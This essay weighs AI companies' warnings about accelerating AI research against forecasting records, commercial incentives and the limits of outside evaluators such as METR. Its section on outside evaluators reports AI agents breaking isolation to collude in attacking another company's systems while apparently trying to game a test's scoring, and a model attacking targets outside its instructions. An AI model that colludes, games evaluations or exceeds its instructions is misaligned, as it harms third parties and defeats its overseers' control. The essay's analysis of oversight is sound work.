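The technology writer Ramez Naam asked in September where the "intelligence explosion" was. On his reading, scores on OpenAI's tests of real research tasks had been flat, although AI should be improving at those tasks if it is taking over AI research. METR's report doesn't fully address his objection. The benchmarks behind its main figure use easily checked tasks, and METR accepts that they may exaggerate the real improvement. It also says that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed.

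In September, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the claims made for language models, disputed that OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra was artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine that can match people across most kinds of mental work. He and Amodei could both be right, because Marcus was disputing how capable the systems are, while Amodei's claim was about how fast they were improving.

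Academics had raised similar doubts about Anthropic's June report. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, a critic named Giansiracusa says that AI writing more of the code shows the technology is helpful but is no cause for alarm. Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology accused the big companies of joining a "hype train".

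Naam's objection is the most useful to outsiders because they can check it. If AI is taking over research, scores on realistic research tasks should start to rise, and anyone can see whether they do as long as companies keep publishing them. The charge of "hype" is harder to test because a company can exaggerate a real trend.

### How much the commercial interest matters

Anthropic's shares began trading in November, two months after Amodei's essay. In September, Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that the company was warning about powerful AI while preparing to sell shares in a business that builds it. Warning that a product may soon improve itself also advertises the product. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but observes that Amodei's company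 is currently winning that competition. Karpf is willing to suppose that the concern is genuine, but he objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and would object even if everything in the essay were true.

Others draw the opposite conclusion from the same position. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, which discusses an earlier essay, Ojha rejects the charge that Amodei stokes fear to protect his market position. Ojha sees him as someone close to the technology who feels obliged to describe what is coming. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto found that reactions to the September essay ranged from calling it a marketing ploy to calling its proposal far too weak for the danger. The Chinese newspaper Global Times read the essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI industry.

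The essay alone can't show whether the chief executive believes his warning. One who believed it would probably have published the essay, but so might one who only wanted investors to think his models were powerful. If the two were equally likely to publish it, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the essay is not evidence for or against his sincerity.

METR found better evidence when it compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". A company inventing the acceleration to impress investors would probably have overstated it.

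But Anthropic also had a reason to understate how much AI was speeding up its research. Its safety policy ties extra precautions to thresholds, one of which concerns this kind of speedup. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but said they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. The company could therefore benefit from reporting a large speedup to investors and a small one in a safety report, so an outsider has to ask which audience a document was for.

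Actions that cost a company money should be more convincing than essays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that "our track record validates the overall strategy". Anthropic had also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei proposed five principles for legislation, including a waiting period before a company may use a powerful new model to help build the next one.

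Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts the voluntary waiting period at 14 days, compared with the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants in law. Parekh also reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is poor evidence of what the delay will cost, but investors evidently didn't see it as a heavy sacrifice. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judged that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), wanted a ban on AI too powerful for people to control.

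Amodei appealed to the company's record of conduct. Even a perfect record would show that the company keeps its promises, but not that it is right about how fast AI will advance.

### Forecasts that came true late, or not at all

Hinton's best-known forecast was wrong. In 2016 he told an audience in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. An American medical graduate needs at least five years to become a radiologist, so a student who took the advice would have avoided a profession that turned out to be short of staff. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic had more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. Hinton told the New York Times that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only reading images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the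 direction.

His explanation is partly fair, since AI became good at many image-reading tasks. But radiologists also advise other doctors, perform procedures and take responsibility for difficult cases, and hospitals kept needing more of them. Hinton knew far more about neural networks than about hospitals, and as with Le Verrier's two planets, success on one problem didn't carry over to the other. His warning to Congress also combines a claim close to his own field, about how fast AI will improve, with one further from it, about how long governments have to respond.

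Amodei has also expected change sooner than it came. In March 2025 he said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026. So even at his own company, where the change came quickly, it probably took at least twice as long as he had said.

His September warning will be harder to score. He wrote that he worried a swarm of agents "could be capable" of taking over the internet within 6 to 12 months. If nothing happens by September 2027, he can say that the agents had the ability but never used it, or that the safeguards worked.

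*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, is much easier to grade because it gave dates and numbers. Its lead author, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, and his colleagues described AI taking over AI research during 2027. When they graded their predictions for 2025, they found that the progress they could measure had been about 65% as fast as predicted, while most of their predictions about general developments were on track. At that rate, a change they expected in two years would take about three. They graded themselves and had some freedom over what to count, but they reported a result that made their forecast look too fast.

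By November, thezvi thought METR's doubling put AI several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. METR measured how quickly scores on well-defined tasks were rising, so someone would have to check that the scenario meant the same thing by "faster research" before counting this as a success for the authors.

Less worried forecasters have tended to make the opposite mistake. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert on its panel was substantially underestimating AI progress, as both groups in its 2022 tournament had done. According to thezvi, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. METR's result is a little more credible because its researchers weren't trying to confirm what they already believed.

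So far, an outsider would have done reasonably well by assuming that insiders' forecasts were too early and the typical expert's too late. This is only a rough rule, since it comes from a handful of forecasts, mostly about test scores or code. None of them was about whether AI systems will escape human control.

### Picking forecasters after the fact

People often take a forecaster seriously because of a few striking successes, and AI has had a great many forecasters. If 1,000 people each guess the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, the chance that at least one of them gets all ten right is

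1 − (1 − 1/1,024)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.62.

About 11 of the 1,000 will get at least nine right.

A perfect score on ten questions is still much better evidence than a perfect score on five. If ten of the 1,000 answer such questions correctly 90% of the time, a perfect scorer has a 78% chance of being one of them. If only one is that good, the chance falls to 26%.

To avoid mistaking luck for skill, one can choose the forecasters first and then count all their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute does this with a fixed panel, but it can also be done with one person. Kokotajlo had become known partly for a 2021 essay that described the next five years of AI, which many people thought had held up well. But readers may have noticed him because he happened to be right. *AI 2027* is a cleaner test of his skill because he was already well known when he published it, so the 65% is more informative than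 the praise for the earlier essay. Hinton's forecast about radiologists also avoids this selection problem, since he is famous for his research, but that also means his fame was never evidence that he could predict dates.

### Outsiders who were allowed in

Some people outside the companies have seen part of the evidence, and what the public can learn from them depends on what they saw and what they could publish. In August METR investigated the July incident at OpenAI, in which AI agents broke into another company's systems. It reported that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The public has good reason to believe the attack happened, because the company that was attacked disclosed it before OpenAI did and had no reason to protect OpenAI. METR also judged that the agents were mainly trying to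 find out how the test would score them. Outsiders have to trust METR on this, because the conclusion depends on how it interpreted the agents' records.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulation with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off. The model attacked targets outside its instructions in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model. An outsider can conclude that the newer model was more likely to do this under those conditions. The figures don't show how often it would happen in ordinary use, where the safeguards are on and the task is different.

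METR's November report on Anthropic covered the most important question but showed the public the least evidence. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers had found most informative. The researchers could still publish their main conclusions and disclose the redactions. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have reached a different figure.

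Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining the causes of the speed-up would help competitors and give others "a roadmap" for going faster. This argument is reasonable if the acceleration is real and dangerous, but it would also be convenient if Anthropic merely wanted to keep its methods secret. Anthropic could address much of the concern about checking METR's work by showing the same material to a second group of reviewers, chosen by someone else and bound by the same secrecy.

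Anthropic has since started a longer arrangement with the embedded evaluators that Amodei promised in September. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have office space at Anthropic and access to many of its internal systems, though not to customer data or the design of its models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may publicly object to. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's work on biological weapons, needs approval to publish.

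Like Captain Steele at Midway, the evaluators can look for flaws in evidence that outsiders never see. If they report no flaws, how much that should reassure outsiders depends on how likely the evaluators were to find one. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks six people can't audit a company of Anthropic's size and will spend most of their time keeping up, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

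Krell's doubt matters much more when the evaluators find nothing. Suppose they have a 30% chance of reporting a serious problem if there is one, and a 5% chance if there isn't. They are then 6 times as likely to report a problem when one exists as when none does, but only about 1.4 times as likely (0.95/0.70) to give a clean report when there is no problem as when there is one. If the company can block unfavourable reports, a clean record is even weaker evidence. So METR's criticism of the August risk report is stronger evidence than its agreement with the rest.

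Outside evaluators have limited independence from AI companies. METR takes donations and refuses payment for its evaluations, but the companies give it free access to their models and choose which evaluators to admit. If an evaluator is too harsh, other companies may not invite it.

A law can remove some of that choice. Illinois now has a law on outside audits of AI developers, and Amodei's November principles include mandatory testing and auditing. An auditor usually compares what a company did with a written standard, so an outsider can conclude from a clean audit that the company probably followed its procedures during the audited period. The audit doesn't show that the procedures were strict enough, especially if the company wrote them. It also wouldn't settle whether Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, unless the law also made the company publish the data behind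 the estimate.
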